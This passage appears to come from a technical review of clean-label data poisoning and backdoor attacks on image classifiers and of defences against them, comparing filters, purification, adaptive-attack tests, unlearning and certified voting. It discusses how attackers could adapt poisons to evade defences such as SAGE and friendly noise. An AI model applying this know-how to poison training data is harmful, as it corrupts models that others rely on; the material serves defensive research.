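| Yang and colleagues | Gradient matching, 8 | 25% | 21% |
| Han and colleagues | Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 10% |
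| Liu and colleagues | Gradient matching, 16 | 75% | 75% |
| Han and colleagues | Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 10% |

Two teams found that deep k-NN had almost no effect on gradient matching, and the third found a very large effect. The way the defence works supports the first two results. Deep k-NN relies on poisons clustering around the target in feature space, which gradient matching doesn't require, and Peri and colleagues warned that the defence might be less effective without such clusters. The low detection counts of Han and colleagues also support those results, since 461 of the 500 poisons were still in the training set at ε = 16. The drop in attack success that they reported is the odd result, and a change of recipe could explain it.

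### Purification with generative models

Another approach is to clean every training image instead of deciding which ones to remove. PureGen, a method from 2024, uses a generative model to move each possibly poisoned image towards images typical of the training data, over hundreds of steps, until the poison's perturbation has gone. The model is either a diffusion model (DDPM), which removes noise in stages, or an energy-based model (EBM), which scores how natural an image looks.

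*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), from a team that includes PureGen's designers, replaces these steps with a single pass. An encoder reduces each image to an 8-by-8 grid of vectors and replaces every vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the grid. The 512 vectors are meant to capture what a bird looks like but not the fine changes an attacker has made. A second network learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp pictures. The purifier trains on the poisoned dataset, so the defender needs no clean data.

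The comparison covers gradient matching in networks trained from scratch and bullseye polytope in fine-tuned networks. The table gives success rates and clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Bullseye polytope: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 94.84 | 46 | 89.84 |
| EPIC | 10 | 85.14 | 42 | 81.95 |
| Friendly noise | 0 | 91.15 | 8 | 87.82 |
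| JPEG compression | 0 | 90.00 | 0 | 90.40 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0 | 90.93 | 0 | 91.53 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1 | 92.98 | 0 | 87.52 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0 | 92.80 | 0 | 91.43 |

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller, stopped both attacks as completely as the trained purifier PureVQ-GAN. PureVQ-GAN's advantage in these tests was higher accuracy, by 2.8 points against gradient matching and 1 point against bullseye polytope.

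EPIC performed far worse in Branch and colleagues' tests than in its designers' own. Yang and colleagues, who designed it, found that it reduced bullseye polytope's success rate on fine-tuned networks from 80% to 0% in 20 trials, whereas Branch and colleagues report a drop from 46% to 42%. The reason is hard to trace because Branch and colleagues don't give the number of trials or EPIC's settings, and the entries for EPIC and friendly noise in their reference list lead to unrelated papers.

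Their image-quality figure also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. They report a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels between the rebuilt images and the originals. This corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.6 out of 255 per pixel, while an attacker with ε = 8 can change every pixel by up to 8. If the purifier copied poisoned images that closely, most of the perturbation would survive. But the figure is an average over all the images, and the purifier may be less faithful on the 1% that are poisons. Measuring the error on the poisons separately, against their base images, would show how much of the perturbation the purifier removes.

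## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

In most of the trials above, researchers crafted poisons for an undefended victim and then applied a defence. An attacker who expected the defence would craft different poisons, just as gradient matching attackers apply random crops and flips during crafting because their victims use them in training. A researcher who had tested only poisons crafted without these crops and flips might have recommended cropping as a defence.

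An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Geiping and colleagues note that researchers who study altered test images have long insisted on testing defences against such attacks, but that poisoning researchers have been less rigorous about it.

### Why unadapted attacks can flatter a defence

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a general weakness of filters that unadapted attacks don't exploit. As Geiping and colleagues summarise it, an attacker can craft poisons that score low on whatever measure of abnormality a filter uses. Yang and colleagues also cite the study when they warn that poisons placed close together may not look like outliers. The study dealt partly with attacks on overall accuracy, so its results don't show how often a triggerless attack would get past a filter. Its argument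 still applies to such attacks because it depends on how the filter works rather than on the attacker's goal.

Defences that change the training procedure can also look better than they are, because most changes to the procedure weaken poisons crafted for the old one. A test with an unadapted attack therefore can't show whether the defence would withstand poisons crafted for the new procedure.

Tests with unadapted attacks are still useful. An informed attacker can always fall back on the unadapted attack, so the defender should expect at least that attack's success rate. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials against Deep k-NN, which was enough to show that the defence had failed there without an adaptive test. A rate of 0% shows that the defence stops poisons made without it in mind, which protects against attackers who reuse published poisons or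 don't know what defence they face.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

In a fair test, the researcher has to state what the attacker knows about the defence and then optimise the attack again with the defence in place. For example, an attacker may know that the victim uses Deep k-NN without knowing k. If the defence adds random noise instead, an attacker who knows this still can't know which noise the victim will draw.

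The adapted and unadapted attacks should use the same targets and seeds, and both should also run without the defence. Otherwise, a failed adaptive attack may only mean that the adaptation weakened the attack. Geiping and colleagues had this problem when testing their own defence, which trains the network on practice poisons. Simulating the defence at every step of crafting weakened the attack, because the added randomness hid the gradient that the attacker needed. They got a stronger attack by changing only the network on which the attacker crafts the poisons. Researchers should therefore try several adaptations and report the strongest.

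The test should also report the attacker's computing cost, so that readers can judge who could afford the attack.

### Deep k-NN with different neighbourhood sizes

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the defence but kept the attacks fixed. They tested the bullseye polytope and convex polytope attacks against Deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with those of its k nearest neighbours. The victim trained a final layer on 500 images, 50 per class, including 5 or 10 poisons. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over 50 targets and eight victim networks.

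| k | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons | Convex, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.5 | 37.25 | 57.75 | 51.25 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 6.75 | 49.25 | 14 |
| 4 | 14.75 | 2.5 | 46.75 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0 | 31.25 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 26.5 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

With k = 8, the defence stopped almost all bullseye polytope attacks that used five poisons, but attacks with ten still succeeded in 31% of runs. Stopping the ten-poison attacks required a k of about 22, which fits the rule that k should be more than twice the number of poisons. At k = 22, the filter removed nearly all ten poisons and only about 21 of the 490 clean images.

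Bullseye polytope and convex polytope were almost equally strong without a defence, but with ten poisons against deep k-NN (k = 1), bullseye polytope succeeded 49% of the time and convex polytope 14%. Deep k-NN's designers had tested it on feature collision and convex polytope, so part of its early success may have come from the choice of attacks.

The k needed to stop the attack depended on the target. Aghakhani and colleagues also attacked ten photographs of flowers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A k of 50 completely protected ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but the attack on the flowers still succeeded 66% of the time, because no cluster of correctly labelled images surrounds them. To stop it, the defender needed a k above 150 and had to remove more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

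None of these attacks was adaptive, because Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They expect, but didn't test, that an informed attacker would do better by accounting for the neighbourhood test when crafting the poisons, or by adding poisons close to the existing ones so that more of them pass.

### Training on generated poisons against an informed attacker

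Geiping and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their defence. The attacker knows the victim's architecture, training procedure and defence, and trains a network with the same settings before crafting the poisons on it. This gives the attacker a better estimate of the gradients or features that the poisons have to match. The attacker can't predict the victim's random starting weights or the order of the training images, but if the victim starts from a pretrained network, the attacker knows its exact weights.

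The defender must also choose an attack to generate the practice poisons. Geiping and colleagues tested the defence both with the attacker's own method and with gradient matching. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack and setting | No defence | Practice on the same attack | Practice on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope, fine-tuning | 80 | 0 | 8.3 |
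| Bullseye polytope, last layer only | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Feature collision, last layer only | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Gradient matching (squared error), last layer only | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| MetaPoison, from scratch (not adaptive) | 69.5 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is more realistic, because a defender wouldn't know which attack to train against. The defence did about as well in both columns, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For MetaPoison, Geiping and colleagues downloaded poisons crafted for undefended networks, so that row doesn't show how the defence performs against an attacker who knows about it.

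Low success rates for an attacker who knows this much are better evidence for a defence than any test with an unadapted attack could provide. But most of these rates are based on only 20 trials, and the 8.3% is consistent with one success in 12. In a separate test, which probably used ten trials judging by its error bars, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 40%.

The defender also has to choose in advance how large a perturbation to train against. An attacker who knew that bound could exceed it, though the changes would be more visible. The attacks in these tests stayed within ε = 16.

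Geiping and colleagues also adapted attacks to some of the competing defences. Ordinary adversarial training failed against poisons crafted with similar noise when its training noise was smaller than the attacker's ε. But they describe no attacks adapted to the filters. Under transfer learning, activation clustering and spectral signatures did better than training on generated poisons, perhaps because the attack was not designed to evade them.

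### Friendly noise

Liu and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to friendly noise would take too much computation. They accept that an attacker might account for the optimised part of the noise, but point out that the victim also draws new random noise at every training step. If that noise moves each of p pixel values up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2ᵖ possible patterns, far too many to check.

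The attacker doesn't have to check every noise pattern. Attackers already handle random crops and flips by sampling some of them at each step of crafting the poison, and they could sample noise the same way. Whether this works depends on how well a small perturbation survives the noise on average, which can't be inferred from the number of patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of sampling with Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack. They made 24 poisoned datasets for each version of the attack and tested each on 1,000 images carrying the trigger.

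| Noise used in crafting | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% ± 7.6 | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
| Random | 80.3% ± 8.1 | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| Random and friendly | 79.1% ± 8.3 | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the defended rates lie within each other's error bars. But both adapted attacks did slightly worse than the original without the defence and better with it, which is consistent with the adaptation having worked. If the sets of runs are independent, the rise of 9.5 points has a standard error of 12.6 points and a 95% interval from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 34. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether adaptation helps. Because Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack, the result also does not show how well friendly noise would resist an adapted triggerless attack.

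### EPIC and SAGE

EPIC, the defence by Yang and colleagues, drops images whose gradients are isolated, so an attacker who knows this would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together during training. Yang and colleagues argue that crafting such poisons would take too much computing time and might weaken the attack. They also argue that starting from similar base images wouldn't be enough, because small changes to an image can alter its gradient in very different ways. They leave open whether a more careful choice of base images could work.

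"Not All Poisons are Created Equal", which introduced EPIC, describes a worst-case attacker who knows the defence. However, its main from-scratch test used a benchmark's published poisons, which were made for undefended networks. EPIC cut the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1% in that test, but this doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows the defence.

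Han and colleagues likewise argue that SAGE would be hard to evade, but they leave adaptive tests to future work. An attacker could try to make the poisons less similar to the confirmed poisons or more similar to the confirmed clean images. The attacker can't compute these similarities directly without the weights of SAGE's feature network, and even with them doesn't know which images the expert will confirm. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows which images will be confirmed.

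Keeping the weights secret may not help much. The feature network is a ResNet-18 trained on a public dataset for about 30 minutes, so an attacker could train a similar one and use it to craft the poisons. Only an experiment could show whether poisons that evade the copy also evade the original. The attacker's uncertainty about which poisons the expert will confirm is also limited, because the attacker made all of them.

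Han and colleagues identify a more basic weakness in SAGE, which assumes that a few confirmed poisons resemble the rest. An attacker could try to evade it by making the poisons more varied. This requires no knowledge of the weights or the verified set, but it might make each poison less effective. Han and colleagues propose measuring that trade-off to see whether an attack can evade SAGE and still work.

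### How much knowledge to assume

A defender who assumes that the attacker knows everything could reject a method that would stop most real attacks. Real attackers often know much less about the victim's model than attackers in experiments do. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time when the attacker's substitute networks shared no training images with the victim's pretrained network. Bullseye polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time when the networks did share training images, but the victim's network had also trained on twice as many images in that test.

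A poisoning attacker also has to act before the defender, because the poisons must be in the dataset before training starts. The defender can choose a defence after collecting the data, so an attacker who has prepared for Deep k-NN may face a different one.

A defender can't rely on the method staying secret. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have both put their code online. Geiping and colleagues point out that the defender also can't notice a targeted attack and adjust the defence to it, so the settings have to work against attacks the defender hasn't seen. They describe their informed attacker as close to the worst case and argue that hiding any detail from the attacker can only help the defender.

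The time an attacker needs to adapt depends on the defence. Training on generated poisons is among the slowest defences, and a from-scratch trial took Geiping and colleagues about eight hours on one graphics card. Roughly half of that was the victim's own training. The attacker needed just over four hours to train a defended network and five minutes to craft the poisons, which is manageable for anyone with a single target. A researcher has to run both sides in every trial, which takes about 160 hours for 20 trials. Long running times are therefore a better reason to keep an adaptive test small than to assume that attackers won't adapt. They are hardly a reason for either with SAGE, which takes four minutes to scan all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

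Yang and colleagues assume much the same attacker as Geiping and colleagues, one who knows the victim's whole method but not its random draws. This is a sensible standard for experiments, because a defender can easily keep the draws secret and change them for every training run.

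## Experiments that vary the number of poisons

Few filters catch every poison, and the ones they miss may be enough for the attack to succeed. The number needed depends on the target, how the victim trains the network, and which poisons remain.

### Success at different poisoning rates

Xu and colleagues varied the number of gradient matching poisons in CIFAR-10 and measured how often the attack succeeded. They targeted images of dogs because attacks on these almost always succeed at the usual poisoning rate of 1%. They compared hard targets, which have a high ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), with easy ones, which have a low EPA. The third column of the table gives the share of 500 poisons that a filter would have to catch to leave the number in that row.

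| Poisons | Poisoning rate ρ | Share caught | Success, hard dogs | Success, easy dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0% | 96% | 99% |
| 375 | 0.75% | 25% | 96% | 100% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 50% | 74% | 96% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 75% | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90% | 26% | 66% |

Reducing the number of poisons from 500 to 250 lowered the attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points on hard dogs but only about 3 on easy ones. With 50 poisons, or one training image in a thousand, the attack still succeeded in two-thirds of the runs on easy dogs.

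The published rates are all multiples of 1/80, which fits eight runs on each of ten targets per group. If so, the standard errors are about 12 points for the 66% rate and 7 points for the 26% rate. The 40-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but another ten dogs could give quite different rates.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues took ten hard and ten easy targets, then raised the number of poisons for the hard ones and lowered it for the easy ones. On the hard targets, the attack success rate was 64% with 500 poisons, 78% with 1,000, 71% with 1,500 and 73% with 2,500. On the easy targets, it was 100% with 500 poisons and still 70% with 50. Fifty poisons did about as well against easy targets as 2,500 did against hard ones, even though 2,500 is half the images in the poison class.

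Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of an attack depends largely on the target, and that adding poisons can't fully make up for a hard one. The experiment shows the plateau for these ten targets, but their explanation for it is an inference. Gradient matching may be bad at coordinating thousands of poisons, and they didn't try another attack at these poisoning rates. Not every attack levels off like this, since feature collision's success rate in the transfer-learning benchmark rose from 22% to 93% as the number of poisons grew tenfold.

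When success plateaus as poisons are added, a filter can also remove many of them without lowering success much. For example, a filter that caught 80% of 2,500 poisons would leave 500, and success on the hard targets would drop only from 73% to 64%. This assumes that the remaining 500 work as well as 500 poisons designed as a full set.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches 80% of the usual 500 poisons, leaving 100, or 0.2% of the data. Xu and colleagues tested rates of 0.1% and 0.25%, and linear interpolation between their results gives an attack success rate of about 85% on easy dogs and 48% on hard ones. The filter would therefore stop about half of the attacks on hard dogs but few of those on easy ones. This is the simplest explanation of why a defence stops only some attacks when ρ is low.

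The explanation makes the same assumption, that the poisons left from a large attack behave like a smaller attack crafted with that many poisons. This may not hold, because gradient matching adjusts all the poisons together, so errors in one poison can offset errors in another.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let each poison's gradient have a part of length a in the direction the attacker wants and a part of typical length b in other directions. Suppose that the attacker has made these other parts cancel exactly across all N poisons. If a filter leaves n poisons at random, the other parts no longer cancel, and the cosine between the combined gradient and the desired direction is roughly

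$$\cos\approx\frac{na}{\sqrt{n^2a^2+n\,b^2\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}}}$$

With N = 500 and, for illustration, b = 10a, the cosine is 1 for the full set, 0.91 with 250 poisons left, 0.75 with 100 and 0.60 with 50. An attacker who had crafted only 100 poisons could have made those 100 cancel. Under this model, random survivors are weaker than an attack designed with the same number of poisons, and the estimates of 85% and 48% are too high.

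Filters don't remove poisons at random, and one that mostly catches the useless poisons would leave a stronger attack than these experiments suggest. An attacker who expects some poisons to be removed could also prepare for this, for example by leaving out a random subset at each step of crafting.

These experiments show that attacks succeed less often with fewer poisons, but it is an inference that the poisons left after filtering follow the same curve. An experiment could test this by crafting 500 poisons, deleting 400 at random, training the victim, and comparing the result with an attack that used 100 poisons from the start. None of the studies of triggerless attacks discussed here reports this comparison.

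### False alarms when poisons are rare

A low poisoning rate also makes a filter's removals less precise. Take 50 poisons in 50,000 images, and a filter that catches 90% of poisons but also flags 1% of clean images. It removes 45 poisons and about 500 clean images, so only one removed image in 12 is a poison. With 500 poisons, the same filter would remove 450 of them and about 495 clean images, and nearly half of the removals would be correct. For a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of removed images that are poisons is

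$$\frac{d\rho}{d\rho+f(1-\rho)}$$

The same arithmetic applies to SAGE. Against gradient matching at ε = 8, Han and colleagues found that it caught 96% of the poisons and removed about 0.7% of the clean images, so 57% of the removed images were poisons. If both rates stayed the same with only 50 poisons in the data, 12% of the removed images would be poisons. SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons, and finding them by random inspection would take 2,000 inspections on average, ten times as many as when 1% of the data is poisoned.

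Losing 500 of 50,000 clean images barely affects a model's accuracy, and false alarms don't let attacks through by themselves. They matter if the defender wants to limit removals, perhaps because a person has to check every flagged image. With 50 poisons, a defender who accepts no more than one false alarm for each poison caught needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A filter that strict usually misses more poisons, and those could still make the attack succeed. This is inferred from the arithmetic, because Han and colleagues used 500 poisons in all their CIFAR-10 tests of triggerless attacks and didn't measure how SAGE performs with fewer.

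### Effective poisons

Which poisons survive a defence may matter more than how many survive. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations from sets of 500 poisons and looked for the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed. They call the members of this subset effective poisons. About 8% of the poisons (40 images) were effective for gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, compared with about 90% (450 images) for bullseye polytope under transfer learning.

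They explain the difference by the number of entries in the gradient that a poison has to match. In training from scratch, the gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, about 11 million for a ResNet-18, and the attacker can't get most base images close to matching it with changes of at most ε. In transfer learning, the gradient has entries only for the last layer's roughly 5,000 weights, so the attacker can make almost any base image match. This explanation fits the two percentages, but it remains an inference because they didn't vary the number of weights alone.

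An even smaller subset than these percentages indicate might be enough, because a set of 500 poisons has 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets and no search can cover them all. Whether some attacks succeed also depends on chance during training, so a subset that works in one run may fail in the next.

Forty poisons make up 0.08% of CIFAR-10. That is close to the lowest rate in the experiment on dogs, where 50 poisons were often enough, so the two findings support each other. They also show why a high detection rate can be misleading. A filter could catch 460 of 500 poisons and still leave the whole attack intact if the 40 it missed were the effective ones. It would have to miss those systematically, because a filter that caught 460 at random would leave about three effective poisons on average.

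Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of ineffective poisons form clusters, while those of effective poisons, which EPIC targets, do not. A filter that detects groups of similar images might therefore catch mostly ineffective poisons. None of these comparisons tested this, because it would require labelling each poison as effective or ineffective before running the filter.

SAGE also looks for similar images. At ε = 8 it left 18 gradient matching poisons on average. If the 8% figure also applies to these attacks, about 40 of the poisons were effective, so SAGE must have removed most of those. The attack then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, as expected whether success depends on all the surviving poisons or only on the effective ones.

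### Attacks that failed with most of the poisons in place

Other results from Han and colleagues are much harder to reconcile with these explanations. Deep k-NN caught only 19 of 500 gradient matching poisons at ε = 8, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The 481 poisons it missed were almost 1% of the data, and with that share of the data poisoned, the attack on dogs succeeded at least 96% of the time.

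Luck could explain how Deep k-NN caught the effective poisons, but the same reasoning fails for Meta-Sift. If losing a single one of the 40 effective poisons were enough to stop an attack, removing 19 poisons at random would stop about 80% of attacks and reduce the success rate from 75% to 15%, close to what Han and colleagues observed. Meta-Sift removed 59 poisons at ε = 22. If 40 were effective there too, a random selection of that size would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, so the attack should almost never have worked, but it succeeded in 60% of trials.

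The suspected difference in training recipes is a more likely reason for the large drop than Deep k-NN being good at picking out effective poisons, though this is also an inference. If Deep k-NN is good at that, it should have worked for Yang and colleagues too, and it barely did.

EPIC, by contrast, removed 58 poisons at ε = 8, which could have included all 40 effective ones. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC dropped most of the effective poisons in their own runs. Han and colleagues didn't count the effective poisons separately, so their data can't confirm this.

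The transfer-learning results fit the idea of effective poisons better. If bullseye polytope needs about 450 of its 500 poisons, removing even a small share should stop it. Deep k-NN removed 65 at ε = 8, and the success rate fell from 100% to 20%. Accuracy stayed the same, so there is no sign that the training recipe changed. Meta-Sift removed between 70 and 105 poisons at the three bounds and cut the success rate to between 25% and 40%, with a small loss of accuracy. The exception is EPIC, which removed 481 poisons at ε = 16, but 3 of 20 attacks still succeeded with only 19 left. This may be because some poisons affected the network before EPIC dropped them, which Han and colleagues could have checked by recording when each poison was removed.

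Bullseye polytope doesn't always need hundreds of poisons, though. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested it with five poisons in a training set of 500 images, it succeeded in more than 40% of runs. The 90% figure is therefore specific to a set-up with 500 poisons and 49,500 clean images.

On TinyImageNet, SAGE removed only about half of the bullseye polytope poisons but still reduced the attack's success. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack depends on keeping a large enough fraction of its poisons. The other defences in the same test don't show a clear pattern:

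| Defence | Poisons removed, of 250 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% |
| Meta-Sift | 3 | 50% |
| Deep k-NN | 78 | 20% |
| EPIC | 87 | 30% |
| SAGE | 126 | 10% |

Meta-Sift removed three poisons on average, and the attack success rate rose by 20 points, as much as it fell under SAGE. With 20 trials per row, chance could explain either change. The number of poisons SAGE removed also varied widely between trials (standard deviation 38). If the attacks that still succeeded were the ones where SAGE removed the fewest poisons, that would support Han and colleagues' explanation, but they don't report results for individual trials.

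### Successes without poisons

No filter can prevent the "successes" that a clean network would produce anyway. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations (13%) for this reason, but that figure overstates how common such successes are. A single network gives each of the 1,000 targets only one label, so the count probably includes every combination for which any of several clean networks produced the poison class. Half of the targets had a high EPA, and clean networks rarely mislabel those. Even if a network mislabelled all 500 low-EPA targets, that would be only 6% of the 9,000 combinations. But the rate can be far higher for a single easy target. Clean networks mislabelled one photograph of a car in 97% of all checks during training. If they mostly choose the same wrong label, an attacker who wants that label needs hardly any poisons.

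This affects the experiment on dogs. Xu and colleagues report excluding such combinations when they compared poison classes, but not when they varied the poisoning rate, and they include no run with zero poisons. The 50 poisons may therefore not account for all of the 66% success rate on easy dogs. The 26% on hard dogs is more trustworthy in this respect because clean networks almost always label those dogs correctly.

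A network can give a target the poison class by mistake even without poisons, which affects how to read a defence's residual success rate. In the tests of Yang and colleagues, EPIC reduced gradient matching's success rate to 1%, with a clean accuracy of 90.26%. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, a network with that accuracy would give a random target the poison class 1.1% of the time without any poisons, so EPIC may have stopped every attack. A defence that lowers accuracy raises this baseline rate, so two defences with the same residual success rate may have let through different numbers of attacks. A researcher can measure the baseline by applying the defence to the clean training set and checking the same targets.

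The opposite problem arises when an attack rarely works even without a defence. Feature collision at ε = 8 succeeded in 3 of 20 undefended trials. Even if a defence stopped all three attacks, the experiment couldn't show that it works, because three trials that changed by chance would all change in the same direction 25% of the time. With paired trials, at least six attacks have to succeed without the defence for even a perfect defence to give a p-value below the usual 5% level. SAGE's drop from six successes to two on TinyImageNet also misses that level, since chance would produce a change that large at least 12.5% of the time.

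Testing at low poisoning rates makes it even harder to tell from a few trials whether a defence works. An attack with 50 poisons succeeded on hard dogs 26% of the time, which is about 5 successes in 20 trials. Even if a defence stopped all of them, the result might not be convincing. The arithmetic is enough to show this limit of 20 trials, but we don't know how many of the partial reductions in published comparisons are due to it.

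### Repairing a model after training

Developers sometimes discover poisons only after they have trained a model. Retraining it without them takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried machine unlearning. These methods use less computation to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in the training set. They were originally meant for people who want their personal data deleted.

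Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, using both targeted attacks and attacks that lower overall accuracy. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning even with a fairly large computing budget, and Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently has little advantage over retraining. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result for gradient matching, reporting that the methods failed even with the complete list of poisons and that only retraining without all of them worked.

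Missing poisons can't explain that failure. A more likely reason, which hasn't been tested, is that clean-label poisons have correct labels. Some unlearning methods push the model away from the labels of the examples it should forget. If those examples are poisoned birds labelled "bird", the model gets worse at recognising birds, but its ability to recognise birds isn't what made it misclassify the plane.

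Other kinds of poisoning give more varied results. *MUBox* (2025) evaluates unlearning methods on mislabelled images and backdoors in a ResNet-18, and also assumes the developer knows all the poisons. How well the methods worked depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One of them, PGU, could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

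A developer will usually find only some of the poisons. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Retraining is then unreliable, because the new model learns from the poisons that the developer missed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that repair gets harder when the developer identifies a smaller share of the poisons.

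Goel and colleagues placed a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by adding a few white pixels to a corner of 500 images and changing their labels to one class. They then removed between 10% and 100% of these poisons at random and retrained a small network, ResNet-9, on the remaining data. Retraining brought no improvement until they had removed more than about 80% of the poisons. Removing 80% leaves 100 poisons, the same number as in the worked example above.

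Goel and colleagues' experiment directly shows that a backdoor attack can still work after some of its poisons are removed. Every poison carries the same white pixels and a wrong label, so each one trains the network to make the same association, and none depends on the others. They didn't test triggerless poisons, which the attacker adjusts together and which may lose their effect sooner as poisons are removed.

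How much it helps to remove bad data also depends on the kind of damage. In another test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in all. Retraining helped steadily more as they removed more of the wrong labels. A developer who has found half of the bad data could therefore expect a partial repair in this case but none in the earlier one.

One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisons. It calculates how important each weight is for the identified poisons compared with the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. For the backdoor, a few weights had extremely high ratios, up to about 800, so the method could disable the trigger without being given the other poisons. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 9 points, from about 91%. The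 method didn't help with the swapped labels, where the highest ratio was below 200 and the effect seems to be spread over many weights.

That study does not test whether a triggerless attack leaves a small group of weights that a developer could shrink in this way. Choosing the method's settings would also be a problem. Goel and colleagues pick settings that keep accuracy high and change the model's labels for the identified poisons. With clean-label poisons, those labels are correct and should not change. It would be more useful to check the target's label, which the developer may not know.

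The developer can also use the known poisons to find the others. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible if the developer knows of few poisons and the changes to them are subtle. But SAGE detected more than 480 of 500 poisons from two confirmed examples, so the approach can work, at least when the attacker hasn't tried to make the poisons differ from each other.

Li and colleagues start from the other end. They assume that someone has noticed one misclassified input, such as the suitcase that passed the scanner, but knows none of the poisons. Their method, Δ-Influence, estimates how much each training image contributed to the wrong label. For training image i, this influence is

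$$I_i=\nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

where ℓ_t is the model's loss on the misclassified input with the label it received, ℓ_i is the loss on the training image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high value means that training on image i made the wrong label more likely. (The published formula has a minus sign, which doesn't fit the paper's description of how the scores change.)

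These scores alone identify few poisons and flag many clean images. Li and colleagues therefore recalculate them after giving the input a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. The influence of the poisons drops sharply, because they were made for that input with that label, while the influence of most clean images changes little or in no consistent direction. The method flags a training image if its score drops by more than a set amount under nearly all these changes to the input. The developer then retrains without the flagged images or applies an unlearning method.

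Li and colleagues tested this on two backdoors and on gradient matching with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, and report that it gave the best repair in every setting they compared. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data also worked well when the flagged set included many clean images, whereas Selective Synaptic Dampening lost much of its accuracy. They add that this method can remove poisoning if the flagged set is reasonably accurate, which is more optimistic than Pawelczyk and colleagues' conclusion. However, two of their three attacks are backdoors, so their conclusion may not hold as well for gradient matching.

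The results are averages over three random seeds. That may be enough for a backdoor, because each model can be tested on many images with the trigger, but a triggerless attack has only one target. If each seed provided one target and all three repairs succeeded, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 63%. The method also can't start until someone has noticed the misclassified input.

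## Proofs for individual predictions

A defence that stops 100 attacks may still fail against the next one, especially if the attacker has adapted to it. A certificate rules this out for one prediction, provided the attacker changes at most a stated number r of training examples. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence, ignores the perturbation bound and changes labels as well as images. The budget bound τ is much weaker, since it applies to only one set of weights.

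Certificates also help when a defender doesn't know the target, because the defender can compute one for every input the model receives. Suppose a model trained on possibly poisoned data labels a photograph "plane", with a certificate for ten changes to the training data. If the attacker made at most ten changes, training on the clean data would have given "plane" too. The defender still has to guess how many changes the attacker made, and the label could be wrong even without an attack.

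### Certifying a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by limiting how many networks each training example can influence. It splits the training set into m parts, trains one network on each, and combines their predictions by voting. Each image is assigned to a part by the sum of its pixel values modulo m. The assignment must depend only on the image itself, because if it depended on the image's position in the dataset, an attacker could insert one image and shift all the later ones into other parts. Training must also be repeatable, so DPA sorts the images within each part and fixes the random seeds.

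Inserting or removing one image then changes only one part, and so at most one vote. The most damaging change turns a vote for the winning label into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The winner therefore survives any number of changes up to about half the gap. With n_c for the votes of the winning label c and n_c′ for those of another label, the exact number is

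$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The outer brackets mean rounding down. Classes are numbered, and the lower number wins a tie, so the term with the 1 in front adds one vote to any class that would win a tie against c.

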